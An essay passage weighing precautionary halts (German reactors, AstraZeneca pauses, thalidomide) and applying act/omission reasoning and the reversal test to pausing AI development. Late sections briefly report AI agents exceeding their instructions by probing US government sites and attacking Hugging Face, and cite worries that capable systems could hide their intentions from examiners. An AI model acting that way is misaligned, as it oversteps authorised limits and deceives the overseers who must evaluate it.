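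A rough calculation also suggests that closing the reactors cost Germany more than the reduction in accident risk was worth. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the eight reactors that Germany closed first would have had about a 1 in 900 chance of such an accident each year. Spending €3 billion a year to remove that risk would be justified only if an accident cost at least €2.7 trillion or so, about fifteen times the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima of about €180 billion. Two accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even if the true rate is four times as high, an accident would still have to cost nearly four times as much as Fukushima. The calculation ignores the cost of storing nuclear waste, and an accident near a large German city might be much worse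 than Fukushima was.

Critics dispute what replaced the reactors in the long run. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* argues that the phase-out greatly accelerated investment in renewables, which helped make clean technology cheaper worldwide. It therefore rejects the claim that the phase-out increased carbon emissions.

Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out*, tested how the phase-out affected Germany's emissions by comparing the country with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of countries that kept their reactors. Czechia makes up about half of the average and the Netherlands nearly a third. The synthetic Germany's carbon dioxide emissions per person from fossil fuels closely matched Germany's until 2010. Germany's emissions then fell more slowly than the synthetic Germany's, mainly because Germany burned more coal, but the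 gap began to close in 2017 and had almost gone by 2021. Loiacono and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the growth of renewables. They also report that Renuart and Li, who used a similar method but counted all carbon emissions, found a lasting increase.

The recovery doesn't show that the phase-out became harmless. If Germany had built the same wind and solar plants and kept its reactors, it could have burned still less coal. The harm disappears only if the phase-out caused the additional building, which a comparison with Czechia and the Netherlands can't establish. Later wind farms also couldn't undo the deaths that coal smoke had already caused. When Loiacono and colleagues checked the early rise with a second method, they found a significant increase in emissions from oil but not from coal. This is puzzling because Germany generates very little electricity from oil, so some of the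 gap may have had nothing to do with reactors.

Estimates of total deaths depend heavily on which energy source is assumed to have replaced nuclear power. The campaign group WePlanet estimated 24,000 deaths, assuming that coal filled 98% of the gap up to 2023. It counted about 1,100 terawatt-hours of lost nuclear output, so its estimate implies roughly 22 deaths per terawatt-hour. If wind power had filled half of the gap, the total would be about half as large.

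Germany's nuclear phase-out remained popular, with 81% support in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people can picture a nuclear accident, especially if they remember Chernobyl, while nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular power station. Regulators who approve drugs face the same asymmetry of blame. But omission bias explains the German decision poorly, because the government acted to change the status quo by closing existing reactors, and Sunstein's availability heuristic explains it much better.

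### The AstraZeneca suspensions

By 10 March 2021 about five million people in the European Economic Area had received the Oxford-AstraZeneca covid-19 vaccine, and regulators had reports of 30 cases of blood clots. The European Medicines Agency said clots were no more common among vaccinated people than in the general population. Even so, 17 European Union countries had suspended the vaccine by 16 March. On 18 March the agency announced that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of these countries soon resumed using it.

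Spain's health minister said that her country had suspended the vaccine "in the interest of caution". That description leaves out the risk to unvaccinated people, who by default remained exposed to an epidemic. Other vaccines could replace only some of the suspended doses because they were still scarce.

The agency's first comparison was reassuring because it counted clots of every kind, but the danger was a rare syndrome that combined clots with a low platelet count. Britain had not suspended the vaccine. In April it reviewed 79 clotting cases, 19 of them fatal, and decided to offer people under 30 a different vaccine, according to The BMJ's *How will covid-19 vaccine safety concerns impact vaccine confidence?* (2021). Britain had given about 20 million doses, so there were roughly four cases and one death per million.

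The average combines age groups that differ greatly. For the British announcement, statisticians at Cambridge University's Winton Centre compared the number of serious clots caused by the vaccine with the number of intensive care admissions it would prevent over sixteen weeks.

| Per 100,000 people | Aged 20–29 | Aged 60–69 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm from clots | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Intensive-care admissions prevented when infections are low | 0.8 | 14.1 |
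| Intensive-care admissions prevented at the peak of a wave | 6.9 | 127.7 |

We can use these figures to estimate the harms and benefits of a pause. If 100,000 people in their sixties wait an extra week at the peak of a wave, about eight more of them will need intensive care, and the pause can prevent at most 0.2 serious clots. If 100,000 people in their twenties wait an extra week when infections are low, the delay leads to about 0.05 extra intensive care admissions and prevents 1.1 serious clots, provided they then receive a safer vaccine. So the same suspension could be foolish for older people but sensible for younger ones. The figures leave out the protection that vaccinated people give to others, and including it would strengthen the case for continuing.

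Before the suspension, Germany and France had restricted the vaccine to people under 65 because the first trials had included few old people. This precaution steered it away from those who needed it most and towards those in most danger from clots. After the suspension, both countries reserved it for older people instead.

### Whether a visible pause protects confidence

Some people defend the suspensions even if they delayed useful vaccinations. They argue that when regulators publicly pause to investigate reports of deaths, they show that they take safety seriously, and the public may trust them more when they later say a vaccine is safe. Officials who continued vaccinating would have lost a lot of trust if the danger had proved real, as it did. Critics feared that the suspensions would themselves reduce trust. While they were still in force, The BMJ's *Restoring confidence after the covid-19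 Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine pause* (2021) predicted "an uphill battle".

Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared how vaccination rates changed over 15 weeks in 19 countries that paused and then resumed the vaccine and in 9 that never paused it. They compared changes so that lasting differences between the countries wouldn't affect the result. After the pause, the share of adults with at least one dose of any COVID-19 vaccine was about half a percentage point lower than it would otherwise have been, and the share with two doses was 1.5 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

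They advise regulators not to abandon normal safety procedures merely for fear of damaging public confidence. This is reasonable advice, but the result doesn't prove that pausing was harmless. The reported significance level implies that the effect on first doses could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about six points to a rise of about five. People in the nine other countries also heard the news, so the pause may have reduced vaccination in both groups without producing a difference between them.

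Survey data on people's intentions are less reassuring. In *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 35,390 unvaccinated people in 28 countries, recruited mainly through Facebook. In countries that suspended the vaccine, the share who said they were unlikely to accept a covid-19 vaccine rose by about 7 percentage points relative to the other countries. But the data end on 28 March, ten days after the agency's verdict, so the change may have been brief. That would explain why Jain and Lorgelly found no clear effect on actual vaccinations.

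The best support for the defence is that trust in governments, health systems and drug companies had been falling, reached its lowest point a few days before the main wave of suspensions, and then levelled off or rose slightly. However, Agosti and colleagues report this trend for all the countries combined, so we can't tell whether the suspensions or the agency's reassurance stopped the decline.

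Confidence in vaccination also held up in Britain, where there was no pause. Researchers found that the share of people who intended to be vaccinated was 83.3% on 15 March and 86.1% on 17 March, as STV News reported in *AstraZeneca jab suspension 'did not deter UK public'*. But the AstraZeneca vaccine's reputation suffered. According to the University of Bristol's *Preference for AZ vaccine declines*, the share of British adults who would choose it fell from 24% to 17% between late March and April, while the share who believed it caused clots rose from 13% to 23%.

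That belief was correct, and in a country with several vaccines it did little harm. Poorer countries had fewer alternatives. The Democratic Republic of Congo postponed its vaccination campaign after the European suspensions, and later gave up about 1.3 million of its 1.7 million AstraZeneca doses because it couldn't use them before they expired. None of the European studies measured this kind of harm.

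### Thalidomide in the United States

The West German company Grünenthal began marketing thalidomide in 1957 as an unusually safe sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration to sell it. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before.

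Under the law at the time, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. The default was therefore approval, and Kelsey had to keep acting to prevent it. She repeatedly told the company that its evidence was incomplete, while the company complained to her superiors. Early in 1961 she read a doctor's letter in a British journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug, and she later asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. In November the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned that it was causing severe malformations. Grünenthal withdrew it within days, and Richardson-Merrell gave up its application the following March.

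Thalidomide damaged more than 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died in infancy. The United States had 17 known cases. The halt there was incomplete because the company had legally given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for supposed trials.

At West Germany's rate, US approval would have led to very roughly 4,000 affected children. West Germany had about 55 million people and perhaps 5,000 affected children over four years of sales. The United States had about 180 million people, and sales would have lasted about a year before Lenz's warning. The number might have been lower, since Americans would have needed a prescription, or higher, since German sales had started slowly.

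Americans gave up little in exchange, because they could take other sedatives. Many of these were barbiturates, though, which are addictive and can easily kill in an overdose, whereas an overdose of thalidomide rarely killed anyone. Some Americans who died of barbiturate poisoning in 1961 might have lived if their doctors had been able to prescribe thalidomide instead. Kelsey's decision was still right, because the harm she prevented was probably much greater.

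Kelsey was also lucky in some respects. She had good reasons to distrust the company's evidence, but when she first objected she had no sign that the drug caused malformations. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962, and Congress changed the law so that a drug now stays off the market until the agency approves it. This made doing nothing the cautious choice for American regulators, which it hadn't been for her.

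### When holding back worked

These decisions suggest that halting an activity as a precaution works well when people give up little and evidence arrives quickly, and works badly when people switch to a harmful substitute.

| Activity | How officials stopped it | What people did instead | When decisive evidence arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese reactors | Mostly by not approving restarts | Burned imported fuel and used less power | No clear date |
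| German reactors | By passing a law | Burned more coal, imported power and built renewables | Nobody was waiting for any |
| AstraZeneca vaccine | By suspending a campaign under way | Waited or took another vaccine | About four weeks after the first suspensions |
| Thalidomide | By objecting every 60 days | Took other sedatives | Fourteen months after the application |

Thalidomide and the German reactors fit this reading best, but the reading needs some changes. Barbiturates show that a precaution can be justified even when the substitute is harmful, if the halted activity is worse. In Japan, Neidell and colleagues attribute the deaths to people using less electricity, so going without can kill people, as a bad substitute can. And a pause that does very little harm to a person of 25 may do a great deal to a person of 65, so officials have to ask who gives up the benefit.

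The evidence about the vaccine and thalidomide also came largely from countries that went ahead. Britain kept vaccinating, and cases there helped reveal the danger to younger people. Kelsey learned what thalidomide did because German families had used it. Waiting had a high option value for some countries only because others took the risk. If every country had refused thalidomide in 1957, it would have harmed no children, but regulators would have had much less chance of learning what harm they had prevented.

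Each of the three positions has trouble with at least one of these cases. Sunstein's warning about substitutes describes Germany well, but a rule of distrusting precaution would have led to thalidomide being licensed. Giving restraint extra weight would have helped Kelsey but done more harm in Japan. Bostrom's method of comparing complete courses of action gives the best answers in hindsight, when we can fill in the numbers. In November 1960 Kelsey couldn't have included the malformations in any calculation, because nobody had connected them with the drug, but her demand for better evidence still protected people from them.

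### Why these cases say little about ruin

We can't learn from four cases how often precaution succeeds. Thalidomide is famous because the refusal proved right, and economists study Germany and Japan because the shutdowns were large and looked expensive. A fair test would start with a list of precautionary decisions, drawn up before anyone knew the results. The list would have to include drugs that regulators delayed for years without finding anything wrong, and dangerous products that they approved on time.

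The cases are even less informative about ruin, because none of them threatened to ruin a whole society. No country could wait and learn from another's disaster if the danger would destroy humanity.

The historical record would also mislead us about such dangers. Suppose governments halt a hundred activities, each of which would have had an independent 1% chance of causing human extinction. If all the halts work, historians will find a hundred activities that never did any harm and will be able to measure only what people lost by giving them up. They may conclude that every halt was a mistake. Yet without the halts, the chance of extinction would have been about 63%.

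## Whether slowing or halting AI development is a non-action

Whether stopping AI development counts as "doing nothing" depends on who is stopping it and what would happen if they didn't. Japan's reactors stayed shut because officials approved hardly any restarts, but Germany had to pass a law to close its own. AI development could also stop through either inaction or action. A company can simply not train its next model, while a government that wants every company to stop has to pass a law, inspect data centres and perhaps reach an agreement with China.

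### Two tests for an omission

If AI development stops, some patients may die of diseases that a later AI system would have cured, and if it continues, an AI system may kill people, perhaps everyone. In each case we can ask whether a particular agent causes the deaths or only allows them. Jonathan Bennett and Philippa Foot proposed different ways to distinguish causing from allowing, and philosophers dispute both.

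By Bennett's test, an agent did harm if few of the other ways she could have behaved would have led to it, and allowed it if most of them would have. Sepielli's *How to Challenge Common-Sense Morality* gives the exact wording, which counts only harm that happens at the same time and in the same way. Woollard's *Most Ways I could Move* explains that Bennett separates acts from omissions in much the same way. "She pressed the button" describes an act because few of the ways she could move would make it true, while "she didn't press the button" is true of nearly anything else she might do.

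Foot thinks what matters is whether the agent starts or continues the sequence of events that leads to the harm. Woollard finds this promising but incomplete because it doesn't explain what makes something part of a sequence.

### Who acts when development stops

Suppose a laboratory decides not to train its next model. Training it would require many people to run particular code on thousands of chips for months. Almost anything else they might do would produce no model, and the patients it could have saved would die. Under Bennett's test, the laboratory therefore only allows those deaths. The same is true under Foot's test, because the diseases were already killing people and the laboratory did nothing to start or sustain them.

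Bennett's test can give a different answer once a training run is under way. Suppose the run will finish overnight unless an engineer stops it. It would finish whether she went home, read a book or answered her emails, so stopping it is an act when judged over that evening. Over the whole year, though, not training a model is an omission. Foot's test gives the same answer for both periods, because stopping a run doesn't make anybody ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which a benefactor rings her attorney to cancel a regular payment and a starving child dies. She performs an action but may only be allowing the death, and philosophers disagree about such cases.

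Companies will go on training AI models unless a government stops them. Few of the things a government could do would stop every company, so by Bennett's test a ban on training causes the deaths of any patients whom AI would have saved. Foot's test is harder to apply. Although the government didn't start or sustain the patients' diseases, it did prevent somebody else from helping, like the enemy who pulls away the firefighter's net in Jeff McMahan's example. But the net was already under the falling man, whereas nobody knows whether the next AI model would cure anything.

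Whether a regulator's refusal counts as an action depends on how legislators wrote the law. If training a large model requires a licence, she can refuse one by ignoring the application, and most other things she might do would have the same effect. If companies may start training after 60 days unless she objects, as they could start selling drugs in Frances Kelsey's time, she has to act to refuse. Under either law, the model is equally dangerous and the same patients are waiting for it.

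If a state really does nothing while AI development continues, it only allows any catastrophe that follows. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China. A government that pursues such a lead by paying for data centres helps to sustain development, so by Foot's test it may be one of the agents that bring about the catastrophe.

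| Conduct | Harm in question | Bennett's test | Foot's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory stops training | Patients die whom AI would have saved | Omission, unless it interrupts a run that would finish by itself | Omission |
| A government bans training | The same | Act | Unclear: it doesn't cause the disease, but it blocks a rescue |
| A regulator withholds a licence | The same | Omission if training needs a licence; act if it goes ahead unless she objects | Unclear, for the same reason |
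| A state lets development continue | An AI system kills people | Omission | Omission, unless the state helps development along |
| A laboratory goes on training | The same | Act | Act |

The last row is the least doubtful. Developers may answer that a rival would have built the system anyway, but they would probably still be doing the harm by Bennett's test too. The test implied that Howard-Snyder's first assassin only allowed his victim to die, because a second assassin was ready to kill the man at almost the same moment and in the same way. A rival laboratory would probably build a different system months later, so any harm would come at a different time and perhaps in a different way.

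### Rival claims to the default

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that the burden of proof is on people who want a moratorium, since governments don't pause most new technologies. People who want a pause usually say that whoever builds a dangerous system has to justify building it. Häggström, for example, demands that developers first show that the risk is small.

The two sides have different agents in mind. Belrose is thinking about a government, whose default is to let companies keep developing AI. Pause advocates are usually thinking about the developers, or about humanity as a whole. If everyone in the industry stayed at home, no new models would appear, so for humanity as a whole, building AI is the act and stopping is the omission. Both descriptions are correct, but neither establishes who should bear the burden of proof.

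Belrose's appeal to most technologies is also selective. Nobody needs permission to sell a new word processor, but a company must show that a heart drug is safe before selling it. We treat the two differently because drugs sometimes kill people. Belrose estimated a 1 to 2% chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure to align AI, that is, to make it pursue the goals its developers intend. Häggström's estimate is in double digits. By the standards we apply to drugs, either figure would put the burden of proof on the developer, though someone who thinks the danger is negligible could reasonably leave it where Belrose does.

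The choice of who bears the burden of proof matters because, if the burden were strict, whichever side bore it would currently lose the argument. Developers can't prove that a much more capable system will be safe, and pause advocates can't prove that a pause would make it safer.

The default can also change as the technology changes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build the next generation of models. At the extreme, each model would build its successor without human involvement. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. Today a laboratory can stop development just by sending its staff home, but with such a system it would have to intervene. By Bennett's test, stopping would then be an act rather than an omission, at a time when the reasons for stopping might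 be stronger than ever.

A leading company's conduct also affects how fast its rivals move. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field, but he thinks this is worth accepting because a leader can also persuade other companies to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic has this influence but thinks its standards are still far too low, so other companies copy both its racing and its inadequate precautions. If he is right, some of the development that Anthropic regards as the default is a response to Anthropic.

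### Andreessen's charge of murder

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed in 2023 that any slowdown in AI would cause deaths, and that such deaths are a form of murder if an AI that was blocked could have prevented them. The first claim may well be true. Amodei, who wants to slow AI development, says that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The second part doesn't follow. Murder normally requires an intention to kill or something close to it, and legislators who ban a technology because they fear it will kill people don't intend that patients should die. People can also kill without intending to, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a driver who hits someone without realising it. So Andreessen could show at most that legislators who pass a ban kill people unintentionally, and even that depends on treating a cure nobody has discovered as a rescue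 already on its way.

If Andreessen counts every death that faster progress would have prevented, he also accuses far too many people of murder. A government that declines to double its medical research budget delays cures too, and so does an investor who funds a social network instead of a drug company. To avoid calling them murderers, he would have to say that blocking progress is worse than failing to speed it up. He would then rely on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which also counts against a developer who releases a system that kills people.

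We can test Andreessen's argument without deciding who counts as a killer. Suppose AI would eventually prevent all of the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom counts, and a six-month pause postponed that by exactly six months. About 31 million more people would die, or roughly 0.4% of the world's population. Lowering the chance of everyone dying by 0.4 percentage points would save as many existing people in expectation. This comparison favors Andreessen, since AI might prevent only some of the deaths and future generations are given no weight. He needs to argue that a pause wouldn't reduce the risk even by that much, which is a claim about safety research.

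### How much action each proposal needs

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A company could have complied mostly by not starting to train such a system. The signatories also wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't stop quickly, but the companies went on training.

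Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is the argument from option value, and it explains how the same person could reasonably reject a pause in 2023 and want to slow down in 2026.

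Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration that, in Bostrom's summary, would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. He adds that they nevertheless seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, drafted a detailed agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and prohibits research leading towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's safe applications. Because the countries don't trust one another, much of the agreement concerns verifying compliance. Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will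 for this.

Under the treaty, developers would do less, but only because governments did far more, including sending inspectors. Someone who called the treaty a non-action would be overlooking the governments' work.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a less demanding proposal on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it or what would happen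 to one that didn't.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

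Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, and it doesn't affect the pretraining loss. A laboratory that had reached the limit could therefore stop improving its pretrained model but continue development by putting the freed computing power into the second stage, and still produce a much more capable system.

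Some companies have already paused on their own. Condon reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal government websites. It had also paused in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Altman and Brockman say that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. So although a company can pause without anyone else acting, the pause can be hard to sustain.

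On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, mainly to give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants legislation that would make all leading companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first.

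*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project of how much these measures would slow progress.

| Measure | Median delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

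Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the model underestimates the effect slightly. The effect is so small because the company's other research continues during the delay. All these figures come from one uncertain model, but if they are roughly right, even the longer waiting period would provide much less time than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Amodei also wants other limits on the pace of development, so his whole programme might provide more.

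Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as the United States needed to keep its lead. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Lifland thinks this will take many years of slower development, longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He takes Amodei to think a slowdown within the United States could be enough.

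### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. For example, a pause on training new models would leave existing systems in use, including any that were already making wars or biological attacks more likely.

Belrose argued that a pause would slow safety research along with everything else. She said that before GPT-3's release in 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose model to study and most of their theoretical work led nowhere, and that a pause would bring back those conditions. One critic replied that newer methods might only be teaching models to play a nicer character, so the failure of the older work doesn't show that the newer work will succeed. Her argument is also weaker now than in 2023, because researchers in a pause would have far more capable models to study.

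She also expected a pause to drive research to countries with looser rules, and to end with a sudden jump in capability because of what researchers call a *compute overhang*. If chip makers keep improving their products during a pause, developers will have much more computing power when it ends. If a developer's computing power quadrupled every year, as in Gan's scenario, it would be sixteen times greater after a two-year pause. A government could reduce the danger by restricting chips as well as training, or by letting companies increase their training runs gradually afterwards, but both remedies require more intervention than the pause itself.

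Enforcing a worldwide pause might require a dangerous concentration of power. Belrose thought that if such a pause worked, the chance of lasting tyranny would be about 30 to 40%, far above her estimate of the risk from misaligned AI. Someone with her estimates should oppose a global pause even if it were easy to arrange. But her estimate of the chance of tyranny is very uncertain. A different critic pointed out that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty has mostly contained the spread of nuclear weapons without creating a world government. Someone else replied that the great powers agreed to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons only after they had plenty themselves. An AI treaty would be harder to negotiate, because the United States and China would have to restrain themselves as well as everyone else.

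### Whether a pause could become permanent

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He thought governments might do this by banning it openly, extending a temporary pause, or regulating AI so strictly that nobody could build it. His example of an extended pause was Germany, where a three-month moratorium after Fukushima turned into the nuclear phase-out.

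Barnett expected officials to find it hard to end a pause. If developers had to prove that their systems were safe, they might fail for decades, because a capable system could hide its intentions from its examiners. Meanwhile, the compute overhang would grow, increasing the fear of what would happen when training resumed.

The experiments on omission bias suggest another reason. Officials who order a pause change the default course. Ten years later, the pause is the status quo, and ending it is the act people would blame someone for. Status quo bias and omission bias could then both help keep the pause going, even if they once made people reluctant to start it.

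A ban can last, but not every ban does. Scientists adopted a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in 1974 and soon lifted it, while many countries still ban human cloning. Barnett also cites the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to a treaty in 1963. But the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961, so the moratorium is at least as good an example of a pause that collapsed. Germany's closure of its reactors is also a doubtful precedent, because an earlier law had already scheduled it.

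Barnett also argued that a long halt would need more and more enforcement. He estimated that the price of computing power halves every two to three years. If a ban on chip production made computing power ten times as expensive, hardware progress would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. He also cited an estimate that better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision about every nine months. If AI in general improved at that rate, the two kinds of progress together would cancel the ban's effect in about two years. This explains why Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research into algorithms as well as large training runs, and why Barnett feared that a halt lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

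These two worries conflict, since a halt that is nearly impossible to enforce is unlikely to last forever. Barnett could reply that governments might build an oppressive surveillance system and still fail to enforce the halt. Supporters of the treaty can answer that an unwanted halt would still leave people alive to repeal it. The strength of that answer depends on whether future people matter, because those who die during a long halt gain nothing from its repeal.

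Legislators can make an accidental halt less likely by setting an end date for a pause. If the law expires after a year unless parliament renews it, doing nothing ends the pause instead of prolonging it. But a divided parliament might then let the pause lapse just when researchers had discovered a serious problem.

### What the label can settle

Whether a policy is an act or an omission can matter when the alternatives are otherwise equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case from Frances Kamm in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander can turn it towards five others. It seems clear that she must not turn it, even though five people die either way. Many philosophers think she may turn it if only one person is on the other track, but Judith Jarvis Thomson, who devised that version, later changed her mind.

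If a ban would cause about as many deaths as it prevented, a government might similarly have a reason not to impose it. But estimates of the risk from AI are too far apart for this to settle the matter. Belrose put the risk at 1 to 2%, while Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain. They would have little reason to drop their treaty on learning that a ban counts as an act, and Belrose would have little reason to support a moratorium just because a laboratory can stop training without doing anything.

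Legislators have to decide what happens when evaluators can't agree on whether a new AI system is safe. Altman and Brockman want laboratories to show that they have enough safeguards before passing a limit. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model that presents an unacceptable risk. If evaluators argue for six months without reaching a conclusion, the laboratory has to wait under the first rule but can go ahead under the second.

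## The reversal test applied to the pace of AI development

Whether AI is now developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed is a separate question from whether a slowdown is an act or an omission. People who defend the present speed may have good reasons, or they may just be used to it. The reversal test can help tell the difference, but Bostrom and Ord designed it for debates about human enhancement, so we first have to decide which parameter to vary. Who bears the burden of explanation depends on whether we vary the pace of progress or the level of capability.

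### The pace of progress

Amodei and Lifland both think slower progress would be better, although they disagree about how much slower. They therefore pass the simple reversal test, but passing shows only that they aren't defending the status quo, and they could still be wrong.

Someone can want slower progress without supporting a pause. If the best pace is half the present one, a small reduction would help but a complete stop would go too far. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts who signed that year's open letter, every signatory who took part thought AI was developing too fast, but many thought a six-month pause was neither realistic nor the best solution. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position. He prefers "pacing", going faster when we are comfortable with security and slower when AI threatens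 to overwhelm our institutions.

People who want faster progress pass the test too. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* describes President Trump as wanting America to race ahead. But opposing a slowdown isn't quite the same as thinking faster would be better. A politician who opposes both a law that would slow AI development and a subsidy that would double its pace has to explain why the current pace is best.

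She might say that fast and slow progress have different drawbacks. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that we learn about partly by expanding it and partly by waiting. We can't undo a quick expansion if the technology turns out to be dangerous, but waiting postpones the benefits. The best speed may therefore lie in between, and at that speed we should oppose a change in either direction.

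The present speed of AI development depends on competition, the supply of chips and how much investors will spend. None of these selects for the speed that is best for everyone, just as evolution didn't select for the best level of human intelligence, so we have little reason to think that AI companies have found it. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that firms are more willing to take risks than society would like, so they recommend that a regulator cap how far a firm may expand in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives.

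The pace also keeps changing. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

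If METR is right, our politician has to say which speed she is defending. If the speed of early 2025 was best, AI is now developing about twice as fast as it should. If today's speed is best, AI was developing much too slowly in early 2025. She could reply that the best speed has doubled as well, perhaps because AI has accelerated safety research, but she would need evidence for that.

A single company's pace is easier to defend than the whole industry's. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that a company that pauses while its rivals continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, without making the world any safer. The company can consistently oppose both slowing down alone and speeding up, since speeding up would leave it less time for safety work. But if all the companies slowed down together, none would lose its place. The risk of falling behind is therefore a good reason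 for a company to keep up with its rivals, but it does little to show that the whole industry is moving at the right speed.

### The level of capability

If the parameter is how capable the best AI systems are, the burden of justification shifts to people who want a halt. Suppose someone supports Scher and colleagues' treaty, which would stop AI from becoming more capable, and would also oppose replacing today's models with those of 2024. She thinks both more and less capability would be worse, so we can ask why the best level is the one companies happen to have reached this year.

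The question is awkward for anyone who also signed the 2023 letter, which proposed stopping at the level of GPT-4. AI is far more capable now. If the highest acceptable level is always the current one, we should suspect status quo bias. The letter seems premature in hindsight to Koh and Sanguanmoo, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and we have learned a great deal from them.

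However, the current level of AI capability is special in one respect, because it is the highest anyone has tried. Suppose AI becomes catastrophically dangerous above some threshold. If we knew where the threshold was, we should generally want AI to improve to just below it. But if we don't know, even the next improvement may be too risky.

Suppose each further step in capability brings a gain of 1, crossing the threshold brings a loss of 50, and the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten steps. The next step has a 10% chance of crossing it, so taking that step brings an average loss of 5 for a gain of 1. Going back a step would lose 1 without making us safer, because we already know the current level is below the threshold. A change in either direction would make things worse on average, so the supporter of the treaty has met her burden.

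She can also explain why she keeps giving the same answer. If the first five steps prove harmless, the threshold must lie at one of the other five, and the risk of the next step has risen from 10% to 20%. Someone who was right to oppose a further step in 2023 might have more reason to oppose one now. But this assumes that there is a threshold within the ten steps. If every step instead carries the same unknown risk, each harmless one is evidence that the risk is low, and she should gradually become less worried.

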